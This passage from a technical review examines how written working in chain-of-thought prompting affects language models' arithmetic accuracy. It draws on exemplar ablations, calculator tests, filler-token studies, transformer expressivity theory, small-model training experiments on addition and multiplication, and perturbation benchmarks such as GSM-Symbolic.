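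| Prose and equations, results wrong | 18.5 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 16.5 |

A chain of bare equations kept 61% of the benefit of full working with text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four models, and 65% with plain davinci, but only 25% with text-davinci-001 and 9% with OPT. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. With that few, differences of 2 or 3 points mean little, but the 12-point gap between full working and bare equations for text-davinci-002 is less likely to be due to chance.

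Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens*, repeated the comparison with Llama2-7B on the GSM8K test set. The model scored 16.8% when the exemplars showed full working, 13.4% when they showed only equations, and 12.6% when they showed the text and results without the equations. Words and equations contributed roughly equally to accuracy.

None of these chains had named variables. A label such as "second" or "total" could partly replace a sentence by recording what each number means. This might be one reason why Chunked Symbolism lowered average arithmetic accuracy by only about 3 points, although the models in that trial were also much stronger. A direct test would give the same model the same chain of equations with and without the names.

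In two experiments, the intermediate results mattered more to accuracy than the equations that produced them. When the exemplars had blanks in place of intermediate results such as the 74, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 29.5%, only 3 points above direct answering, even though the exemplars still showed the right operations in the right order. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh removed the equations but left the intermediate numbers in the sentences ("that is 4 more toys"), PaLM kept about two thirds of its benefit from the written working.

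OPT and davinci fit this account less well, since they kept at least half of the benefit despite the blanks. They may have filled in the missing numbers when they wrote their own solutions, while the models trained to follow instructions may have copied the blanks. Accuracy figures alone can't confirm this, so someone would have to read the solutions and count how often each model left a blank.

### Handing the arithmetic to a machine

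To see how many errors came from arithmetic alone, Wei and colleagues let each model finish its prose working, then used a Python program to recalculate every equation and carry each result into later equations. The model still chose all the equations, so a correction usually meant that it had made only an arithmetic mistake.

| Model | GSM8K, % | With calculator, % | MAWPS, % | With calculator, % |
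|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.4 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 42.7 |
| LaMDA 137B | 14.3 | 17.8 | 57.9 | 69.3 |
| GPT-3 175B | 46.9 | 49.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Codex | 63.1 | 65.4 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.9 | 58.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

On the easy MAWPS problems, the calculator removed more than a quarter of the errors made by the two weakest models, which often found the right equation but calculated the answer incorrectly. The stronger models made few mistakes of any kind on MAWPS. On GSM8K, the calculator removed only 3 to 6% of each model's errors, so nearly all the failures involved something besides arithmetic.

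Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and reached a similar conclusion. Arithmetic was the only fault in 8% of them. One of these problems involved counting the thorns on 3 bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose. The model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, but the product is 600. Another 16% of the solutions had a wrong number in otherwise sound working, 22% left out one step, and 54% needed major changes, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question. Arithmetic errors appeared alongside these other mistakes in 34% of the solutions.

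This may be consistent with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that written steps help models much more with execution than with set-up. They measured which errors disappear when a model writes out its steps, whereas the calculator test measures which errors remain. If written steps prevent most arithmetic slips on small numbers, most of the remaining errors will be in set-up. The models and problems also differ, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the results.

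The calculator isolates execution imperfectly. It can produce the right answer from a wrong equation, as it would have in the ping-pong problem. It also misses arithmetic that the model does in words. In a problem about 36 penguins, LaMDA wrote that a third of them, 12, went swimming, but gave no equation for the calculator to check. The program finds results to carry forward by matching strings of text, which can go wrong, and PaLM's score on ASDiv fell from 73.9% to 72.6% with the calculator.

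Program-of-thoughts prompting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes further and has the model write its reasoning as a program for a computer to run. PAL, a similar method by Gao and colleagues, raised Codex's score on GSM8K by about 6 points over prose, compared with 2 points for the calculator. The exemplars differed, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, a program states all of its arithmetic explicitly, and writing one may also help with set-up because the model has to define each quantity before using it.

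### Exemplars with mistakes in them

If a model learns how to solve problems from its exemplars, exemplars with bad reasoning should ruin its answers. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this with exemplars whose steps don't lead to the answer. In their version of the chocolate problem, the working subtracts 32 from 42 to find how many more chocolates the sister has, adds 35, and then subtracts 6, which has no basis in the problem, to get 39. The table gives accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions.

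| Model | Direct, % | Valid exemplars, % | Invalid exemplars, % | Share of benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 92% |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 76% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | All |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that invalid exemplars achieve "over 80-90% of the performance" of valid ones. That percentage includes questions a model could answer without any working. For text-davinci-002, invalid exemplars kept 73% of the improvement that valid ones gave over prompting without working. The loss is also too large to be chance, since the model answered 134 questions correctly only with valid exemplars and 62 only with invalid ones.

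The models still did surprisingly well with invalid exemplars. When text-davinci-002 got the right answer, its steps were nearly always valid, so it had copied the exemplars' format but not their logic. Flan-PaLM's accuracy did not fall, probably because it had been trained on worked arithmetic problems and so hardly needed the exemplars.

Some other changes reduced accuracy far more. When Wang and colleagues used exemplars whose solutions had a different subject and different numbers from their questions, such as a solution about cutting hair for a question about chocolates, text-davinci-002 scored 11.0%, lower than when it answered directly. In 15 of the 20 solutions they examined, the model had written about something irrelevant to the question. Shuffling the sentences of the working while leaving the numbers in order reduced accuracy to 25.8%. The model apparently learned from the exemplars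 to stay on the subject and take the steps in order.

Other corruptions gave more mixed results. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the numbers in their exemplars with Greek letters, and PaLM still scored 25.7%, against 27.4% with numbers. With wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, it scored 24.4%. Rai and Yao also found almost no loss from wrong results with Llama2-7B, which scored 16.5% instead of 16.8%. But Ye and colleagues found that wrong results reduced text-davinci-002's accuracy from 57.5% to 16.5%, 10 points below direct answering.

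This last result is odd, because the same model did fairly well with the invalid exemplars written by Wang and colleagues. Those exemplars use pointless operations but evaluate them correctly (42 − 32 is 10), and all but one end with the right answer. The exemplar that Ye and colleagues print has the right operations but wrong results, such as 32 + 42 = 62, and therefore ends with a wrong answer. The model may have copied wrong arithmetic more readily than pointless reasoning.

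That explanation would also fit the rest of the table from Ye and colleagues. With wrong results in the exemplars, both instruction-trained models scored lower than when answering directly, while the two plain models, OPT and davinci, still gained about 10 points or more. If the explanation is right, a plain Llama2 or PaLM should also do well despite the errors. But this compares separate studies with different prompts, and nobody has tested the explanation by putting both kinds of mistake into the same exemplars.

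None of these experiments shows that the working a model writes is unimportant. A model shown a corrupted exemplar can still write correct steps of its own. In the experiment with late working, the exemplars were correct, but the model's own steps came too late to affect the answer, and the benefit disappeared. Together, these results suggest that an exemplar mainly prompts a model to write out its steps, and that those steps raise its accuracy. To test whether an answer depends on a particular step, an experimenter has to change that step in the model's own solution.

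### Dots in newer models

For a while, later tests supported the earlier finding that writing dots didn't improve accuracy. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* describes experiments in which models wrote unrelated text, such as "a b c d e", before solving a math problem. This did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, then showed that a model can learn to use dots. They trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of short groups of digits and has to determine whether any three groups add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three groups add up to 10 in both positions, which counts as 0.

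When the list had enough groups, the model failed if it had to answer immediately, even after five times as much training. With dots before the answer, it reached 100% accuracy. The model could, for example, store the sum of a different pair of groups in each dot's hidden state. The next layer could then check every pair against the remaining groups at the same time, and the model could use the results at the final token to determine whether any pair matched.

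That method works because no pair depends on the result of another. In a word problem, the second step usually needs the result of the first, and a dot doesn't record that result for later passes. Pfau and colleagues also found that the model learned to use dots only when its training included worked solutions that broke the puzzle into such independent parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, weren't enough. They therefore thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but warned against assuming the same of larger ones.

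Some newer models do benefit from filler text. In tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 907 mostly easy competition problems without any written reasoning. It solved 45.2% of them without filler and 51.1% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Rows of dots, dummy Latin text and several repetitions of the problem worked about as well. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference, so the gain probably didn't come from a hint to take more care. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model in these tests with a measurable gain.

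The null result from 2022 therefore no longer holds for all models, but filler is still a weak substitute for written working. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems. Reasoning added 45 percentage points, compared with about 6 for filler. Repeating the problem may have a further benefit, because on the second reading a model can interpret the start in light of the question at the end.

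Formula-style prompting could therefore make a newer model slightly less accurate, even if the words it cuts carry no information, because the model gets fewer forward passes. Judging by the figures for Opus 4.5, this loss should be small compared with the benefit of the intermediate results, which a chain of equations keeps.

A model can also produce intermediate results without writing them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes large models that carry out several steps of reasoning over dots or counting sequences, and recovers intermediate values from the hidden states at those positions. Dots or lines of algebra may therefore be an incomplete record of what the model calculated.

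## Theory and controlled training: what writing intermediate results adds

In the ablations, written working raised accuracy mainly by putting intermediate results before the answer. One reason this helps is that a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence in a single forward pass. Experiments on small models also suggest that models learn a calculation far more easily when their training includes the intermediate results. This second reason may matter more for ordinary sums.

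### One multiplication, with and without working

To multiply 347 by 86 on paper, most people write two partial products and add them:

347 × 6 = 2082
347 × 80 = 27,760
2082 + 27,760 = 29,842

A model that answers directly has to start writing 29,842 without the first two lines. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute a product digit by digit. Each column's total is the sum of the products of the digit pairs that belong there, plus the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry.

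| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4×6 + 7×8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 | 8 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| Thousands | 3×8 = 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| Ten-thousands | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every digit except the units digit depends on carries, and the leading 2 is a carry. A rough estimate may give the leading digit, but the middle digits need exact carries. Once the partial products are written out, the remaining addition has only one carry, from 8 + 6 = 14 in the tens column, which changes the hundreds digit from 7 to 8.

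The three lines of working contain no words, and adding a sentence such as "Next, we multiply by the tens digit" would not give the model a number it needs later. If the working leaves out 2082 and 27,760, as in "347 × 86 = 347 × 6 + 347 × 80 = 29,842", it still shows the right plan, but the model has to do both multiplications and the addition in the few forward passes that produce the answer. In a word problem, fewer words can be cut, because some of them help the model find the right equation.

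Tokenization adds a complication, because a single pass may have to produce three digits at once. Current models usually use tokens of at most three digits, as Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. Grouping digits from the right splits 29842 into 29 and 842, while grouping from the left splits it into 298 and 42. Grouping from the left also splits 2082 into 208 and 2, and 27760 into 277 and 60, so the digits that the model has to add together sit at different places in their tokens.

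### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer can do one step that depends on the result of the previous step. A 30-layer model can then do 30 such steps in one pass, along with many independent steps in parallel. When the model writes a result, that token enters the next pass at the first layer, so all 30 layers can continue from it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

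To make the argument precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using these gates and gates that take a majority vote. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its internal numbers grows at most logarithmically with the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey such results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

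Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this limit to evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets. They assumed that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Under that assumption, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate every expression directly unless its width grows faster than any power of the expression's length. They proved the same for solving systems of linear equations.

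With written steps, a model with five layers can evaluate expressions of any length, and one with four can solve the equations. The required width doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The steps in these proofs are written entirely as formulas, and each step copies the expression with one operation replaced by its result, as in (2 + 3) × 4 − 6 = 5 × 4 − 6 = 20 − 6 = 14. The proofs use a form of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, each of which takes one token, so they show that written steps help with long expressions, but not that they help with long numbers.

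The number of written steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Li, Liu and colleagues' argument for a related result explains why. A handful of written tokens has few enough possible values that a single pass could try them all in parallel.

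If the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For their constructions, Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention (the mechanism that copies information between tokens) and a slightly modified way of rescaling hidden states.

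Li, Liu and colleagues proved a similar result without letting precision grow with the input. In their construction, each written token records the output of one gate, so T tokens are enough to simulate a circuit of T gates. The proof allows a different network for each input length.

A model can also perform more dependent steps without writing text. A looped transformer does this by running its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such a network can do any deterministic calculation that a written chain can, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps. The theory therefore supports repeated computation with access to earlier results, which ordinary language models do by writing.

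### A suitable network may exist without training finding it

These theorems establish that some setting of a network's weights could carry out the computation. Training might never find that setting, and a prompt might not get a trained model to carry out the computation. Feng, Zhang and colleagues leave open how prompts trigger written working, and in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still described relating the theorems to trained models as a central challenge. The limits on a single pass also concern inputs that grow without bound, whereas a school problem with four operations may need far fewer dependent steps than a large model has layers.

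This gap matters for multiplying whole numbers, which is a problem in TC⁰. Feng, Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can multiply n-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps if its width grows with n² and its precision with the logarithm of the input length. At a fixed low precision, such as the 4-bit formats that people use to save memory, the width would have to grow faster than any power of n. Depth alone therefore can't explain why a model with ordinary precision fails to multiply four-digit numbers.

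*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points to a difficulty in learning instead. One example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Changing any one digit changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that a transformer needs very finely tuned weights to represent a function this sensitive, so training on long inputs rarely succeeds. Writing out running results makes the tuning much less delicate. Multiplication is also highly sensitive but addition is not, which fits the finding that transformers learn addition more easily.

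Written steps could help in training just by providing more information about how to solve the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this with small transformers that had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, a task that probably lies outside TC⁰. One group wrote each partial result and could read it back. A control group was trained to predict the same partial results but never received them as input. Only the first group solved the task well, while the controls mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing, so having the results as input mattered. The controls did well, as the theory predicts, at adding moderately long sequences of numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, which a shallow network can do in parallel.

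Feng, Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast. Three-layer models trained on step-by-step solutions were almost perfect on expressions with four to six operations and on systems of three to five equations. Models with three to five layers that were trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. After training on expressions with up to 15 operations, a model that wrote out its steps still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. These models learned one fixed format from large sets of worked solutions, so the results are evidence about training rather than prompting.

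### Addition in four formats

Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a 10.6-million-parameter model from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits, and compared four formats. For 358 + 267, the plain format gives 625, and the reversed format gives the same digits from right to left, 526. The third format, brief working, also records the digit and carry for each column (5 carry 1, 2 carry 1, 6 carry 0). The fourth, detailed working, spells out every step. They then fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,000 sums in each format.

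| Format | Training examples the small model needed for 100% | GPT-3 Davinci, % | GPT-3 Curie, % | GPT-3 Ada, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Never reached it | 34.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Reversed digits | More than 4,000 | 80.9 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| Brief working | 2,000 | 88.7 | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| Detailed working | 1,000 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The reversed format adds no intermediate steps, yet in one set of runs the small model averaged 99.9% accuracy with it and 92.7% with the plain format. The digit order explains the gap, because a model that writes the leftmost digit first has to compute whether a carry will arrive from the right, which can depend on every column. When it writes from right to left, it needs only the current column's two digits and the carry from the previous column.

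A model doesn't have to write down the carry, because the previous column determines it. If the two digits in that column add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. If they add up to 9, there is a carry only if the column received one itself, in which case the digit already written for it is 0 instead of 9.

Detailed working reduced the number of examples that the models needed, but each example was much longer. The reversed format taught the small model addition with the fewest training tokens in total. For the fine-tuned GPT-3 models, detailed working almost eliminated the effect of model size. Ada, the smallest, went from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. Brief working hardly helped it, so the amount of detail a model needs may depend on how much it can already do in one pass.

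Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues also checked whether the small model had memorized sums. They removed 500 numbers from the training data and tested the model on sums that included them. It got 100% of these right in the reversed format and 94.4% in the plain one, which rules out recall of whole sums. But no model could add numbers with more digits than it had seen in training. Even when training included both shorter and longer numbers, the models struggled with a length that was missing. They had learned more than a list of sums, but not the full column procedure taught in school. The failure on longer numbers may partly come from how the model marks the position of each digit, since it had no practice with the later positions.

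### Why multiplication is harder to learn

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer model on about 80,000 products of four-digit numbers. The model wrote the units digit first, as in the reversed addition format. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole answers. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the leftmost one. Those digits depend on many digit products and on carries from the columns to their right. A 12-layer model failed in the same way.

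Two changes to the training solved the problem. One was implicit chain of thought, a method that Deng and colleagues developed. Training begins with the partial products and running sums written out, then removes a few of those tokens at each stage until only the question and answer remain. The resulting two-layer model got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any intermediate results.

The other change required the model, during training, to also predict the column total from its hidden states at each digit of the answer. It used no written working. For 347 × 86, the totals would be 42, 84, 58, 29 and 2, as in the table above. Accuracy rose to 99%.

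Two layers are enough for four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training didn't produce the solution. Bai and colleagues examined the model trained with implicit chain of thought and found that its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier tokens. The second layer retrieves the products needed for each digit of the answer. Intermediate results were essential to learning this method, although the trained model keeps them in its hidden states and never writes them out.

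Their claim that making the model larger doesn't help is too strong. They tested only one larger model, and they cite 2023 work by Yang and colleagues in which a 2-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. The added training goal is also specific to multiplication.

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that this is a property of multiplication itself. Each step of schoolbook long multiplication involves only two digits and a carry, so the distance comes from how the network lays out the calculation. On this view, a layout that keeps related digits close together would fix the problem. The reversed format for addition gives this view some support, since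 reordering the digits was enough to make a hard task easy.

### Spelling out column addition in a prompt

A prompt can show a model how to write out each column of a sum without changing the model's weights. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) tried this in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, using the Codex version of GPT-3 with three exemplars in the prompt and 100 test sums for each length. When numbers were written in their usual form, exemplars that worked through the columns did no better than exemplars that gave only the answers.

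They then put commas or spaces between the digits, so that 347 became "3,4,7". When the exemplars gave only answers, the model now failed completely. Exemplars with column working restored much of the accuracy on the comma version, but it remained lower than for ordinary numbers. Anyone who can do column addition could handle the commas, so the model's skill with ordinary numbers probably depended on familiar tokens, which often contain several digits. The model may instead have read the separated digits as a list, since three exemplars may not be enough to show that the digits form a number.

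GPT-2 reached high accuracy with spaces between the digits after Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues trained it on that format, so separate digits aren't harder in themselves. The unfamiliar format and a lack of practice together hurt GPT-3.

Akyürek and Akyürek also removed parts of the column-by-column working, one at a time. Accuracy fell when they left out the digit and carry for each column, or the line that collected the digits in reverse order before the final answer. It also fell when they stopped labelling the carry in sums such as 1 + 8 + 9, so that nothing marked which number was the carry. This last result is some of the most direct evidence for labelling values, which Chunked Symbolism does with named variables. Calling the model "a perfect calculator" instead of a robot made little or no difference. They tested only 100 sums per length, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

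Algorithmic prompting, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the same approach further by using examples that explain each operation of an algorithm in enough detail to leave little room for interpretation. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues drew on it for their formats that show the working, so their results with the detailed format show how similar text performs as training data.

### How short can the working be?

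Amiri and colleagues proved a minimum length for written working in a simplified transformer, where each attention unit looks at just one earlier token. For parity and multiplication, the working must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input, however compact the notation. This is consistent with the proof that a transformer can multiply in one pass, because that proof allows attention to combine information from many tokens at once.

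In an experiment on parity with up to 500 digits, ordinary transformers succeeded when trained on working that included only every second or third running result, but not when the working was much sparser. Filler dots helped much less. A model can evidently skip a running result if its next pass can recover it from the result before it.

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) compared 31 prompts for shortening a model's working. One was a bare form of formula-style prompting: "Only use numbers or equations." The table shows accuracy on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro Math, a set of difficult multiple-choice problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

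| Model | Step by step, % | Numbers or equations only, % | Bullet points only, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 (585) | 79.4 (221) | 75.0 (185) |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 (506) | 68.8 (189) | 63.0 (128) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.8 (324) | 76.6 (130) | 75.8 (167) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.8 (296) | 63.2 (147) | 61.8 (155) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4 (551) | 63.4 (304) | 70.0 (193) |

The equation prompt cut the length by 45 to 63% and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average. This loss was somewhat larger than the one Chunked Symbolism caused on easier problems. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, while Llama's fell by 11 points.

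Lee, Che and Peng argue that the length of the working matters far more than its form. They propose that each question has a "token complexity" for a given model, a minimum number of tokens below which the model fails and above which it succeeds. A threshold fitted to each question correctly classified about 90 to 97% of the answers as right or wrong. The estimated minimum for GPT-4o averaged 24 tokens on GSM8K, compared with the 266 it wrote when asked to think step by step. On MMLU-Pro Math, the figures were 121 and 586.

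Some of this agreement is built into the method, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results it had to classify. A question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, also fits the rule automatically. The minimum depends on which prompts they tried, so another style of working might succeed with fewer tokens. Llama's results are hard to explain by length alone, since its answers in equations were over 100 tokens longer than its answers in bullet points but scored 6.6 points lower.

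Responses with more intermediate results also tend to be longer. Under a ten-word limit, a model may fail because it has no room to write all the intermediate results it needs. To separate the effect of length from the effect of intermediate results, an experimenter could hold the number of tokens fixed and vary how many of them record intermediate results.

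## Tests that change the numbers, the wording or the length of a problem

Long multiplication works as well for 23 × 18 as for 24 × 18, whether the numbers count kiwis or litres, but recall and template-matching depend more on familiar material. Researchers have therefore changed problems in ways that keep the mathematics the same, or only make it longer, to see whether accuracy falls. Since 2022, these tests have produced some of the best-known evidence that language models match patterns, though some of that evidence has other explanations and newer models no longer show several of the failures.

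### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models calculate better with numbers that appear more often in their training text. They used three open models, the largest being GPT-J-6B, because the training text was public and they could count how often each number appeared in it. The questions included multiplication problems such as 23 × 18, where the first number was below 100 and the second was 50 or less.

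With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most common tenth than when it was in the rarest tenth. For addition, overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. The model was over 20 points more accurate on multiplication problems with 24 than on those with 23. Converting units of time showed a similar pattern, except for decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

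A general procedure should work equally well on numbers that are common in print and numbers that are rare. However, common numbers also tend to be easier to calculate with. Numbers like 2, 5 and 10 appear very often, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Each tenth contains only about ten numbers, so a few easy ones could account for much of the gap. This objection applies less to the comparison of 23 with 24.

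If frequency does cause the difference, GPT-J-6B may have memorized the answers, since the test has only about 5,000 different products, few enough to store. It may instead have learned more reliable heuristics for numbers it saw more often. The results are evidence against GPT-J-6B using a general procedure, but they don't show which of these alternatives it used.

### Longer numbers

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) varied the number of digits instead. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew to five digits.

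Even a sound procedure would lose some accuracy on longer problems, because each extra step is another chance for a mistake. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² one-digit products. If 1% of those products were wrong and every other step were right, accuracy would fall from 91% on three-digit problems to 78% on five-digit ones.

The fine-tuning experiments by Dziri and colleagues are harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million small multiplication problems, up to three digits by three digits or four by two. It became nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions that showed every step of the long multiplication gave the same result. If a system gets 99% of three-digit products right and its only errors are random slips, it should still get about 98% of four-digit products right. GPT-3 must have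 learned something tied to the sizes it was trained on, although unfamiliar digit positions may have contributed to the failure.

The wrong answers also contained correct parts, especially the first and last digits, which a model can often get right without doing the rest of the multiplication. Dziri and colleagues conclude that models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they saw in training. That fits their results for GPT-3, but they go too far in suggesting that transformers may be inherently limited here, since very small transformers have learned to multiply four-digit numbers when trained with other methods.

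Newer models can multiply longer numbers before they fail. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models tested solve over 90% of three-digit multiplication problems without written working, but that frontier models still cannot do five-digit multiplication this way.

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models were excellent at addition with or without long reasoning. On multiplication, each model that did little or no reasoning averaged at most about nine correct leading digits out of 15. Models did much better with long reasoning, but a single difficult calculation took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that the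 commercial models used hidden calculators, so the scores are upper bounds on what the models can compute on their own.

They regard such long working as a sign of poor arithmetic, but writing out a procedure requires many tokens. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 one-digit products, so writing each one out with its carries could easily take several thousand tokens.

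Small models' errors can give clues about what happens without that working. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the rightmost digits wrong, they usually still got its parity (odd or even) right. For example, they might answer 29,862 for 347 × 86, which is 29,842. Wrong digits further left tended to be off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. This pattern looks like the result of combining partial rules, some more reliable than others. Recall of whole products or random slips would not obviously produce it.

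### A cipher with an adjustable number of steps

Changing the length of a multiplication changes both the numbers and the amount of work. With a shift cipher, an experimenter can change only the size of the shift and keep the procedure the same. The cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". To decode the text, you move the letters back.

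*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used this task to compare several explanations of what a model does when it writes out its steps. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew. This would happen if the model moved each letter one place at a time and sometimes made a mistake.

Two other results don't fit step-by-step decoding. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which is no easier than 12 for someone counting places but is the most common shift in ordinary text. Models also decoded likely messages much more accurately than unlikely ones, although the procedure is the same for any message. The same task therefore showed signs of memorization, guessing based on probability, and a real but error-prone procedure. A researcher who tested only one shift could easily have found evidence for just one of these.

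### New problems and changed numbers

A model might score well on GSM8K because it saw the test questions in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of newly written problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families did worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

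Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested 25 models, using prompts with eight worked examples in prose. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that affect the answer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24, and another takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces it to $18. In a separate version, they added a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

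| Model | Original questions, % | New names and numbers, % | One more clause, % | Two more clauses, % | Irrelevant clause, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that models don't reason formally but imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The harder versions provide little support for this, because a longer problem gives any solver more chances to make a mistake. The versions that change only names and numbers are a better test, but the drops in accuracy on them are mostly small.

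In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov examined whether those drops could be due to chance. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of more than 3 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall of 6 points could be chance. When they tested each model separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the changed questions and one did significantly better. When they tested independent models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

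Two of those four significant differences may be copying errors. In the results table of the GSM-Symbolic paper, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version both score 25.6% on the changed questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), and Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the changed questions.

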